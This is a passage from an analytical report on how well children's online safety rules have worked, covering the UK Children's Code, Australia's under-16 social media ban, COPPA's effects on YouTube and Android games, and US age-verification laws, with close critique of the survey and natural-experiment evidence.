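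Other laws explain some of the later changes better than the Code does. The end of profile-based advertising in 2023 is consistent with the Digital Services Act, and most changes to recommender systems came in 2022 and 2023, when the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act were approaching.

The rival causes do not explain the changes made in summer 2021 very well, though. Instagram and Google announced their main default changes in July and August, before the newspaper published its reporting and long before the EU law applied. Critics were already attacking Meta's plan for an Instagram for under-13s, which might explain some of Meta's changes but not Google's. TikTok had made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private by default in January 2021, during the Code's transition year, and in August it announced further limits on messages and notifications.

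Comparing countries would help show what caused the changes, but companies often applied a change worldwide or did not say where it applied. Poki, a website for free games with more than 60 million users, is a small exception. 5Rights showed the company evidence that it was tracking children by default. After eight months of talks, Poki set privacy to high, ended precise location tracking and replaced profile-based adverts with contextual ones. It made these changes only for British users, so American publicity and EU law can't explain them. But the case suggests that companies sometimes needed a campaigner to point out the Code.

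So the Code probably caused a good part of the 2021 default protections. It is much less clear how many of the 128 changes it caused, and a list of announcements can't show this.

### The regulator's 747,000 children

The ICO has evaluated its own work twice. Its *Children's code evaluation* (2023) attributed many changes to the Code but acknowledged that services had not fully implemented it, in part because firms may put off big changes until they retire old products. Outsiders the ICO consulted thought enforcement was too slow. The evaluation also found that half of parents helped children get around age restrictions, which is a problem for any protection that depends on the service knowing a child's age.

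In April 2024 the ICO began a two-year push on social media and video platforms. Staff set up accounts posing as children of different ages, recorded the settings on 34 platforms and then contacted most of the companies. The work took the equivalent of about 22 full-time staff, roughly double the number the FTC had used for all its COPPA work. The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025), an interim review published that November, gives the results through May 2025.

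| Area | Platforms engaged | Made changes | Planning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Location | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Age assurance and under-13s' data | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Some platforms appear in more than one row, and the ICO does not attribute two of the changes to its own work. It counts eight platforms that improved after it intervened, and says the changes affected at least 747,000 children in the UK, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17.

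To get this figure, the ICO combined an Ofcom survey of which social media children use with official population estimates. The difficulty is that many children use several of the platforms. If $n_i$ is the number of children on platform $i$, then the number of different children, $N$, must lie in this range:

$$\max_i n_i \;\le\; N \;\le\; \sum_i n_i.$$

The lower limit assumes that everyone on the smaller platforms also uses the largest one. The upper limit assumes that no child uses two platforms, so it is the sum of the platforms' user counts, which the ICO puts at about 2 million. The ICO describes 747,000 as a minimum that avoids double counting, so that figure is probably the lower limit or close to it. The review also gives a figure of "up to 3 million" child users, but a million of those are on platforms that had only planned changes.

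The figure measures how many children use a service that changed something, regardless of how much it changed. Dailymotion, a French video platform, added a pop-up reminding children not to reveal personal information before they upload a video, and wrote a simpler version of its terms. This took its team a few hours. X made a bigger change when it stopped showing adverts to under-18s and removed their option to share a precise location.

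The figure also does not measure how many children received the protection. About 228,000 of the 747,000 were aged 3 to 12, and most social media platforms set a minimum age of 13. Many of these children have presumably given a false age, so a setting for under-18s may never apply to them. The ICO did not yet have evidence of how children experienced the changes.

Some of the changes would have happened anyway. X told the ICO that it would have made its advertising change without the regulator, to match its global policy, but could not say the same about its location change. Dailymotion said it would have acted, but later and differently. The ICO's other evidence of its influence came mainly from its staff, who were "relatively confident" that they had at least partly caused most of the changes.

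The figure is too low in one respect, because it covers only one year of follow-up work on platforms that had not yet complied. It leaves out the millions of children on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok whose settings changed in 2021, so it is close to useless as a measure of the whole Code. It is a respectable total for that year's work, but the empty row for recommender systems matters more. Private profiles are easy for a regulator to check and for a company to fix. The feed is harder to check and to change, and it is more important to the business. The ICO invited two platforms to let it audit their recommender systems, and both declined. It then opened an investigation into how TikTok uses teenagers' data to choose what they see.

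### From default protections to user tools

Wood repeated his study for 2024 to 2026 with a wider range of services. The 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) records 108 changes across 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots. Only five platforms answered the request for information. Several large ones said they lacked the resources to respond, which is hard to believe given their size.

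User tools such as parental controls replaced default protections as the largest category of changes for Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). The other platforms still mostly announced default protections. The 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* attributes this difference to weak enforcement against the largest companies.

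Part of the shift may have a more innocent explanation. The studies count new changes, not the protections in place, so a fall in new default protections doesn't mean that children lost the old ones. A company can only make accounts private by default once. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the big four had already built their defaults and were now putting effort into things that are "easier to announce and harder to verify".

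But the large companies still had defaults to change. In 2026 Snap promised to stop adult strangers from contacting children by default, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. The promise came almost five years after the Code's deadline, and only after pressure from Ofcom under a different law. A series of studies had identified Snapchat as high-risk for grooming, according to Ofcom's *Update tech firms responses to our call for action to protect children*. The UK government also plans default protections for 16- and 17-year-olds against infinite scroll and overnight use, which the platforms had not adequately addressed on their own.

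The growth in default protections on smaller platforms also needs qualifying, because much of it was in age checks, which Wood counts as a default protection. Posos Devrani reports that 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one age assurance method, most often face estimation, while LSE reported that eleven platforms still only asked users their age. An age check can make other protections possible, but it doesn't make the feed safer if the platform still shows children the same one.

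The shift matters because few families use parental controls. Snap told the US Senate that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%, had them in use. Wood also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on unnamed sources at Meta, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents supervising them had adjusted any settings. If both Instagram figures are right, parents had changed the settings of fewer than one in 100 teenagers on the app. A default protection would reach far more children than that, even with a few gaps.

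More tools may even make things worse. Parent Zone's *Empowered or overwhelmed* (2026) found that the tools had become easier to use but so numerous that families might not be able to put together a sensible set. A parent whose child has five apps and a games console has to learn six systems and keep up as they change.

### Do the safeguards work?

All these counts rely on companies' own claims that a feature exists and works. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) is the best-known attempt to check such claims. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, wrote it with academic researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy and with campaign groups including the Molly Rose Foundation and Fairplay. Instagram's Teen Accounts, introduced in September 2024, combine many of the protections described above: private profiles, limits on messages and sensitive content, and notifications muted overnight.

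The team used test accounts to try 47 of the safety features that Instagram had announced for teenagers. It judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight (17%) worked as Meta had described. This is a serious problem for counts based on company announcements, because they still include features that companies have quietly dropped.

Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how its tools work. It said that teenagers placed in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, because a filter that testers can get past may still reduce what an average teenager sees, and the tests did not measure averages. The testers were also critics of the company, and their percentages give a minor comment filter the same weight as a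 block on messages from strangers. Still, outsiders can repeat the tests, but they can't check Meta's reply because only Meta has the data.

Tests with invented accounts can show whether a protection exists, while surveys such as Ofcom's are better for finding out what real children encounter. Neither can show whether muting notifications at night improves teenagers' sleep, which requires an experiment on that feature alone.

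### Fines under UK data protection law

The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for unlawfully using the data of children under 13. It estimated that up to 1.4 million of them had used the app in 2020, so the fine came to about £9 a child. TikTok appealed. The conduct took place before the Code's transition period ended. According to Wood, the ICO had still taken no formal action related to the Code as of May 2024.

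In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice against Snap for failing to assess the risks of its chatbot, My AI. Several million people in the UK were using the chatbot, including 13- to 17-year-olds. The ICO closed the case in 2024 after Snap produced a fuller assessment.

In March 2025 the ICO announced investigations into TikTok, Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur. In February 2026 it fined Imgur's owner about £250,000 and Reddit £14.47 million, in both cases for using the data of under-13s without effective age checks.

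The largest companies changed their defaults in 2021, well before any of these fines, whereas most makers of children's apps were still ignoring COPPA after 18 years. One likely reason is that a regulator can watch four companies much more easily than thousands of developers. The four also faced larger potential fines, because the British maximum rises with a company's worldwide turnover.

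## Surveys of children and parents before and after the rules

Surveys are the main evidence on children's use of online services and their exposure to risks, because test accounts and press releases cannot show how many ten-year-olds use Instagram. The children and parents who answer may forget, guess or lie. Both the UK and Australia have surveyed children before and after a new rule took effect.

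### Parents and the age-13 line

Congress never set a minimum age for social media. Under COPPA, a law about children's data, a child of any age may join a service if its operator has a parent's consent. Facebook and many other companies avoided the consent procedure by barring children under 13 in their terms of use and asking new users for a birth date. The result was something close to a minimum age of 13, with almost no age checks.

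boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, surveyed American parents of 10- to 14-year-olds about this age limit. The sample was national and had 1,007 parents, according to Stanford CIS (2011), an internet law centre. By the parents' account, 19% of ten-year-olds, 32% of 11-year-olds and 55% of 12-year-olds were on Facebook. Thirty-six per cent of all the parents knew that their child had joined before turning 13, and 68% of those had helped to create the account. So about a quarter of parents with children of this age had helped a child past the age limit.

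These parents were doing roughly what Congress wanted, since they knew about the account and had agreed to it. But Facebook gave them no official way to consent. Once the child had entered a false birth date, none of COPPA's protections applied. boyd and colleagues concluded that the law "inadvertently undermines parents' ability to make choices and protect their children's data".

The study is good evidence of how families got round the age limit, but weaker evidence of what the limit achieved. Forty-five per cent of 12-year-olds had no account that their parents knew of, and the limit may have kept some of them away. Parents could report only the accounts they knew about, so the true shares of children with accounts were probably higher, and parents probably knew less about their children's accounts than their answers suggest. Microsoft, which employed danah boyd, also had an interest in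 how the FTC revised COPPA, though the other three authors worked at universities.

A false birth date affects a child's account for years. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13, Facebook's records will list the child as 16 at age 13 and as an adult at 15. The child then misses the default protections that companies introduced for teenagers and passes any later age limit that relies on the date in the account.

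Many younger children still use these services. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian data suggesting that more than 80% of 8- to 12-year-olds have used at least one social media or messaging platform. This figure doesn't measure rule-breaking, because it includes messaging services and because children can use several platforms without an account or through a parent's. YouTube probably accounts for much of the figure. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), 78% of 10- to 15-year-olds had used YouTube in the four weeks before answering the first survey, while only 36% had used TikTok, the next most popular of the platforms the Australian ban covers.

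### The UK before and after July 2025

Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) covers children's use of services and their exposure to harmful content before and after the children's safety duties took effect. Ofcom's wider research includes a regular tracker of children's online safety, passive measurement of what children do online, and a study of their experiences of age checks.

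The result of a before-and-after survey depends heavily on what it counts. A question about whether a child has seen any harmful content counts a child who saw one harmful post the same as a child who saw fifty. A filter that removes some of the posts, or the worst of them, can spare children distress without reducing the number of children counted.

Suppose 70 of every 100 children each see ten harmful posts in a month, and each post has a 5% chance of upsetting the child. The chance that a child gets through the month without being upset is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, so about 28 of the 70 are upset at least once. If a filter cuts the ten posts to eight, that chance rises to $0.95^{8}$, or 66%, and about 24 are upset. All 70 would still report seeing harmful content, so a survey that measured only exposure would show no change, while one that measured distress would show a modest improvement.

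Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to what children see. Children may grow used to the same content, or publicity about a new law may make them quicker to recognise a harmful post when an interviewer describes one. With 1,000 children in each survey, a fall from 28% to 24% would be only just larger than chance would normally produce. Without a comparison group, nobody could say how much of the fall came from the law.

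Passive measurement avoids the problem of memory, but it can't show whether a post upset the child who saw it.

Questions about bypassing age checks have a similar weakness. If few children admit to it, they may mostly respect the checks, or the checks may stop so few of them that bypassing is unnecessary. (Traffic and search data give a different view of evasion, but they mix children with adults.)

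### Australia after three months

Australia planned its evaluation before the ban started. In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each. In March and April 2026, three to four months after the ban took effect, it surveyed about 1,000 of these families again. The first results cover the 803 children who were still under 16. Because the same children answered both times, changes between the surveys can't come from sampling different children.

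eSafety is evaluating a rule that it also enforces, but this is less worrying because the results are not favourable. Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report, and the regulator used a strict threshold for statistical significance.

The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. YouTube accounts fell most, from 33.2% to 23.3%, with smaller but statistically significant falls for TikTok and Snapchat. The changes for Instagram and Facebook were too small to rule out chance. The children were a few months older by the second survey, and older children are more likely to open accounts, so the ban may have had a slightly larger effect than the raw fall suggests. On the other hand, some children may not have wanted to admit in a government survey that they still had an account, although the law doesn't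 penalise them.

Use of the restricted platforms fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. By following individual children, eSafety could see why:

- 37% of all the children had an account both before and after.
- 10% no longer had any account but still used a restricted platform.
- 3% no longer had any account and had not used a restricted platform in the past four weeks.
- 5% had an account at the second survey but not at the first.

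The ban apparently led about one child in 30 to stop using social media, though some of those children may have stopped for their own reasons. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, the same share as before the ban.

#### Why the accounts survived

The children who still had accounts could give several reasons for it.

| Reason | Share of children with an account |
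|---|---|
| A platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They got past the check by some other method | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them past the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

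eSafety blames the platforms for most of this, and the first row supports that view. The second row is harder to interpret. eSafety treats a false age as a way of bypassing the ban, but children were not asked when they had entered it. Some probably did so years earlier to get past the age-13 line, and then needed to do nothing when the ban began. Either way, the platform had accepted a typed birth date, which eSafety had told companies was not sufficient on its own.

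Parents helped much less often than in the American survey of 2011. The two surveys' questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but Australian parents have an obvious reason to be less involved, since children don't need help if no platform has questioned their age. About two-thirds of the parents supported the ban both before and after it started.

#### What parents knew

Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and the share who were sure of it fell from 67.6% to 52.2%. The rise in unaware parents appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

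Some children may have started hiding what they did. Some parents may have assumed that the law had solved the problem, or may not have wanted to tell a regulator that their child was on a banned platform. The last explanation would be harmless, but the first two would mean the ban had left those families worse off, because a child who gets into trouble online needs an adult who knows about it. This result is the most worrying in the survey, and only interviews are likely to show which explanation is right.

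#### What children thought their friends were doing

The share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Parents' views shifted in the same direction, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%.

These beliefs matter because one of the better arguments for a ban is that it helps parents coordinate. A parent who keeps one child off Snapchat cuts that child off from friends, but the child loses less if the friends are off it too. Beliefs about other children had changed more than actual use, which fell by only four points. The shift in beliefs could be the start of a larger change. It could also be a mistaken impression left by months of news about the ban, which will fade as children notice that their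 classmates are still online.

#### Where the time went

The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games daily rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. More children also used Pinterest, Reddit and Kick. eSafety had listed Reddit and Kick as restricted, but not Pinterest. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly.

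eSafety was right to be cautious about calling this displacement, although it looks like it. Most children hadn't lost anything they needed to replace. The first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, so habits may have differed anyway. Without children from another country for comparison, the surveys can't separate the effect of the ban from seasonal change.

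Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, offline activities or problems with excessive use, and 65.4% thought the ban had not affected them. Those who noticed an effect described losses, such as feeling less connected, and gains, such as less pressure to be on social media.

The survey was very unlikely to detect an effect on wellbeing, because only 3% of the children stopped using restricted platforms. If each of them had gained 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing, the average for all the children would have risen by 0.006. The smallest change that reached significance anywhere in the survey was 0.09, 15 times as large. The result therefore gives almost no information about whether leaving social media is good for children.

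### The *BMJ* study and its wide margins

In a second evaluation of the ban, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, Barnes and colleagues surveyed 436 Australians aged 12 to 16 before the ban and 408 of them again about three months after it began.

The share who had used a restricted platform in the past week fell from 95% to 86% among 12- and 13-year-olds, and from 98% to 89% among 14- and 15-year-olds. It also fell by four points among those aged 16 and over, whom the ban didn't cover. Of the under-16s who still used these platforms, 54% to 68%, depending on age, used their own account. Twenty-nine per cent of the younger group used someone else's account, compared with 9% of the older group. Between 15% and 19% used a fake account, and 2% to 3% used a VPN or a similar service.

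The team estimated the ban's effect with a regression discontinuity design. A child one month short of 16 is much like a child one month past it, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the ban works, social media use should therefore jump at age 16. The method needs no foreign comparison group, but it assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that age.

The team found no clear jump in daily use. The estimated difference was about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83 points. That interval includes nearly every possible result, since a difference between two percentages can't exceed 100 points in either direction. The data are compatible with a ban that ended daily use among 15-year-olds and with one that did nothing.

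The main problem was the small sample. Barnes and colleagues planned a study of 450 people, enough to detect a change of 45 points, roughly what halving daily use would have produced. But the analysis could use only participants close to their 16th birthday, which left 49 on one side of the age cutoff and 38 on the other. Australians can also get a learner's driving licence at 16, and in most states it is the age of consent, so social lives may change then for reasons unrelated to the ban. Also, anyone who turned 16 between December and the second survey had spent part of that time under the ban, which blurs the comparison where the method gives the data most weight.

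A cruder comparison makes the rules look more effective. Daily use of social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts one change from the other, gives a reduction of 17 or 18 percentage points. That is quite large, but the estimate relies on fewer than 100 older teenagers and assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Daily use did not fall among 12- and 13-year-olds, staying at about half.

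News reports made the study sound more decisive than it was. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that 85% of the group still used restricted platforms. The figure is roughly right for those under 16, but it includes children who watched without an account, which the law allows. Recruiting through social media adverts may also have attracted families for whom social media was especially important, and two-thirds of the participants lived in New South Wales.

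Researchers from James Cook and Deakin universities found much the same in a later survey, which asked 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 about the ban in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Fifty-seven had lost an account and 60 had received at least one request to verify their age, but 105 (77%) had kept or created an account. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group in February 2024. The sample is small, but the results suggest that platforms were still failing to keep many under-16s from having accounts in the ban's seventh month.

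### A failed rule or one not yet carried out

eSafety first published signs of trouble in a compliance update on 31 March 2026. According to ABC News, the update showed that seven in ten underage children still had their accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok. This sounds much worse than the 42% in the later evaluation, but the two figures fit together if the first describes children who already had accounts. In the evaluation, 52% of children had an account before the ban and 37% had one both times, so 71% of the original account holders still had one.

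eSafety argues that the ban has not yet had a fair test, because platforms have not done the part on which everything else depends. The argument is sound as far as it goes. If half the children with accounts have never had to prove their age, their continued use is no evidence against age checks, just as a medicine left in the bottle is no evidence against the medicine.

In the survey, 13% of the children had lost all their accounts, but most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform. Better enforcement against account holders can't prevent this, because the rule covers only accounts.

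If the platforms had closed every child's account, and the other children had reacted like those whose accounts were actually closed, about 3 in 13 account holders would have stopped using restricted platforms. That is 12% of all children, compared with the actual 3%. Most account holders would still have used the platforms.

The projection rests on only about 100 children and could be wrong in either direction. The children who lost their accounts first may have been the least determined to keep them, so closing the remaining accounts could have less effect. But children have less reason to return once all their friends have lost their accounts, so closing every account could have a more than proportional effect. Children without accounts also can't post or receive private messages, so even the 10% may have had less contact with strangers than before, though the survey did not measure this.

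A government can blame poor implementation for only so long. COPPA had been in force for 18 years when researchers found that most children's apps appeared to break it. A rule that depends on companies finding and removing their own customers should face criticism if they predictably don't. In Australia, the 12-month and 24-month surveys should make it easier to tell whether the rule or its enforcement is at fault. The rule itself will have failed if most children with accounts have faced a proper age check by then and use has barely fallen. If most still haven't faced one, the failure will be one of enforcement.

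### Removed accounts, fines and lawsuits

The companies prefer to measure the number of accounts they have removed. Meta said it removed 1,536,000 Australian accounts for under-16s from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). It also pointed to AI tools that look for underage users, reporting tools for parents and stronger blocks on repeat sign-ups. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reported that by June the government put removals across all platforms at more than 5 million.

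These totals are hard to reconcile with the surveys. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer children had an account, or one child for every 25 accounts removed. Many children have several accounts, and some open new ones after losing the old. Some also had accounts they no longer used, and eSafety's survey counted only accounts on platforms a child had used in the past four weeks. Removals measure how much work a company has done but are a poor guide to how many children have left.

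The companies have fair grounds for objecting to the survey data. Children reported their own behaviour, and they can't observe everything a platform does. A company may estimate ages from activity without asking anyone, so a child who says no platform asked may have been checked without noticing. That wouldn't excuse missing the child, but it would mean the platform had done more than the 50.2% suggests. The law also requires reasonable steps rather than success in every case, and eSafety stated that its evaluation does not assess whether any platform complied. The regulator needs the companies' internal records to settle that question.

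In June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "there are still too many children on social media" and announced that the maximum fine would double. The plan also let eSafety demand documents from the platforms and from outside companies such as app stores and age-check providers. By October the maximum fine was A$109.2 million, and eSafety could question current and former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

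The communications minister, Anika Wells, then said that the eSafety commissioner was using the new powers "to prepare her case". *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) named Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube as the targets. Two days later, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a class action against Meta, a private claim that doesn't depend on the regulator.

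On 3 November, Australia's High Court began a two-day hearing of two constitutional challenges to the country's social media ban. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argued that the ban takes away young people's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit made a similar argument and said that it did not belong in the same category as the other platforms. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out" and a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Wells called the challenges a "sustained ideological attack" on children's right to be free from harm.

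The survey results could help either side in a dispute like this. A ban that removes few children from social media restricts less speech than it appears to, but it also has less benefit to justify whatever speech it does restrict.

### Judging the ban over years

Barnes and colleagues suggest that the full effects may not be visible for a decade. The best reason to wait for later results is that the children in these surveys had already formed their habits. It is much harder to take Snapchat away from a 15-year-old whose friends all use it than to stop an eight-year-old from starting. If the ban mostly works by delaying first use, the children it helps most were in primary school in 2025, and most of them were too young to be included in either study.

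Companies may also improve their age checks after a court fines one of them, and families' expectations may change gradually. The shift in what children and parents believe about everyone else is consistent with such a gradual change.

But waiting also weakens the evidence. The children who were 14 at eSafety's first survey will be 16 by November 2027, when the 24-month survey begins, so the ban will no longer cover them. New apps, new laws and wider use of chatbots will make it harder to attribute any change to the ban. And if the effects might take ten years to appear, supporters can dismiss disappointing results until then. It is better to judge compliance, children's use and wellbeing on separate schedules. A platform can check ages within months, so it is fair to judge compliance now. Children's use should fall within a year or two of proper checks, while improvements in wellbeing could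 reasonably take longer.

eSafety surveyed families again in June and July 2026, with fuller questions about online harms, and planned a 12-month follow-up for November and December. Its evaluation also includes records from children's phones, which will be more reliable than their memories. Barnes's team also planned a follow-up for December 2026. The government must begin an independent review within two years of the law taking effect.

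### The UK follows

In June 2026, the UK government announced plans to stop social media platforms from offering services to under-16s, broadly on the Australian model but with additional restrictions. eSafety's compliance update had already reported that most underage account holders were keeping their accounts, but the *BMJ* had not yet published the first independent study, and eSafety did not publish its own evaluation until July.

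The British government therefore chose to copy Australia's ban when the available evidence showed weak compliance and could not show whether the ban helped children. If the British ban also covers viewing without an account, it will apply to the kind of use that continued in Australia after children lost their accounts.

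## Natural experiments with comparison groups

eSafety's surveys could not separate the effect of the Australian ban from the school calendar, because every child in them lived under the ban. Researchers can do better when a rule happens to cover some products, places or ages and leaves similar ones alone, because they can then make a difference-in-differences estimate, subtracting the unregulated group's change from the regulated group's.

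YouTube provides a simple example. In January 2020 it changed how it treated videos made for children and left other videos as they were. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, followed 5,066 large American channels, all of which had released videos before YouTube announced the change. In 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels released nothing, compared with 5.1% of channels for older audiences. Both shares started at zero, so the estimated effect is

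$$(17.5 - 0) - (5.1 - 0) = 12.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Researchers compare the two groups' trends before the rule to judge whether both would have become inactive at the same rate without it. If children's channels were already becoming inactive faster, some of the 12.4 points would not be due to YouTube's decision.

The method also goes wrong if the rule changes the comparison group. Suppose a children's channel and a comedy channel each post ten videos a month. A rule cuts the children's channel to eight, and advertisers move their money to the comedy channel, which then posts eleven. The method then estimates a loss of three videos a month, although the children's channel posts only two fewer.

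### Children's videos after the YouTube settlement

In 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle an FTC case over personalised adverts on children's videos. YouTube's terms excluded under-13s, but it had told advertisers how popular its channels were with that age group. Under the settlement, YouTube had to identify videos made for children and stop collecting personal information from their viewers. It ended personalised adverts on these videos, stopped using personal data to recommend them, and switched off comments, playlists and alerts about new uploads. Creators had to label their own videos, and the FTC warned that a wrong label could cost them up to $42,530 per video.

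YouTube made these changes worldwide, so Johnson and colleagues compared types of channel rather than countries. Their sample covered 1.8 million videos between July 2018 and December 2020, from 697 channels that made only children's videos, 597 that made a mixture and 3,772 that made none. The table shows their results for the children's channels relative to the channels that made no children's videos. The three quality measures come from the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*.

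| Outcome | Change on children's channels |
|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% |
| Share of videos with mostly new material | −9% |
| Share of videos with captions written by hand | −28% |
| Viewers' ratings | −9% |
| Views | −20% |
| New subscriptions | −25% |

To test for the comedy-channel problem, the team used children's channels from a year earlier as the comparison group. The estimate for videos released by children's channels barely changed. For mixed channels it shrank by more than half, so the drop in their output is less certain. The evidence that mixed channels changed what they made is clearer, since 36% of them stopped making children's videos. Some may have changed very little, because raising a video's target age from 12 to 13 is enough to take it outside COPPA.

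Views fell by 36% among the smallest quarter of children's channels, with no significant change among the largest quarter. The 20% average decline gives every channel equal weight regardless of size, and in 2020 four of the ten most-watched channels on YouTube were for children. The total time children spent watching therefore probably fell by much less than 20%.

The pandemic, which began two months after the change, is another reason for caution. The sample also came from a list of top channels in June 2021, so it missed channels that had collapsed by then, and the true losses may be larger. A separate study of educational channels, which Johnson and colleagues cite, found a smaller drop in uploads, 9.6%.

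The study also can't separate the loss of personalised adverts from the loss of playlists, alerts and recommendations. The loss of personalised adverts probably mattered a lot, as one creator's ad prices fell by 73%. COPPA did not require everything YouTube did. The COPPA Rule lets a service use an identifier to personalise content as part of its internal operations, and some terms of the settlement exceeded the law's requirements, according to Collins, in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group that had complained to the FTC about YouTube, argued that Google chose to put the burden on creators. The estimates are therefore good evidence of the effects of YouTube's way of complying, but weaker evidence of the effects that any compliance with COPPA must have.

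### Children's games after Google's advertising ban

In December 2018, campaign groups complained to the FTC that apps in Google's store were violating COPPA. The following May, Google banned targeted advertising in children's apps and gave developers until September to comply. Some journalists suspected that Google wanted to forestall FTC charges. If so, COPPA was partly responsible for the store policies that cleaned up children's apps. Google's ban went further than the law, though, which allows targeted adverts with a parent's consent.

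*Ban Targeted Advertising?* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2024) compared 2,917 Android games rated suitable from age 10 with the same number rated suitable from 13. The two groups were matched on features such as genre, popularity, price and earlier updates, and followed from June 2018 to March 2020. After Google's announcement, the games rated suitable from 10 became 16.7% less likely to receive new features in a given month.

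Lost advertising money seems to be the reason. Games that had collected identifying data from players had 29% fewer feature updates, while those that hadn't showed no clear change. Developers whose whole portfolio fell under the ban cut back by 35%. The best-rated and most popular games received more updates than before, perhaps because they had less competition.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. It was 10.4% against educational games, which had followed Google's rules for children's apps for longer, and 33.3% against iPhone games. When the researchers included games with every age rating, it fell to 8.3%. Age ratings describe a game's violence and language rather than its audience, so a chess app rated suitable for ten-year-olds may have mostly adult players and may never have come under the ban. Including such apps would make the estimate too low.

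The comedy-channel problem has the opposite effect, because developers with both kinds of game moved their effort to the unaffected ones. When Kircher and Foerderer measured the two changes separately, in a wider set of games, updates rose by 6.3% for the unaffected games and fell by only 4.2% for the affected ones. So part of the 16.7% may be work that moved to games for teenagers and adults, rather than work that developers stopped doing.

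The percentages also sound bigger than the numbers behind them. *Ban Targeted Advertising?* scales its estimate up to 1,685 missing feature updates in ten months across 121,136 children's games, or one for every 72 games. Its estimate for new games is much larger, at 65,712 fewer a year, but it is extrapolated from 198 affected developers to 54,038. Even if those 198 were typical, the margin of error means the loss could be anywhere from about 31,000 to 100,000 games a year. Google's store already had more than 400,000 games, so it is hard to say how many of the missing ones a child would have noticed.

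### Pornography laws in American states

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites where more than a third of the content was pornography to check that visitors were adults. Two dozen other states followed. The laws make a good natural experiment because states adopted them at different times and websites responded differently. Pornhub, the largest site, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, a Czech-owned rival, ignored them.

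Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google Trends, which shows how often people in each state search for a term. They used the synthetic control method, which builds a comparison out of several places when no single one is similar enough. In its simplest form, the researcher looks for a weighted average of states without a law,

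$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt},$$

where $Y_{jt}$ is the search interest in state $j$ in week $t$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to one. The researcher chooses weights that make the average follow Louisiana's searches as closely as possible before the law. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

In the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos rose by 48%, searches for VPNs by 24% and searches for "porn" by 4%. Lang and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and the results held across 3,200 estimates that used other reasonable choices of data and method.

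The rise for XVideos does not cancel the fall for Pornhub, because Google measures each term against its own peak. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), concluded that overall consumption probably fell. Google also infers a searcher's location from an IP address, so a Texan who uses a VPN may appear to be in another state, which would make the fall in Texas look larger than it was. Google Trends can't separate teenagers from adults.

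#### Where 100 hours went

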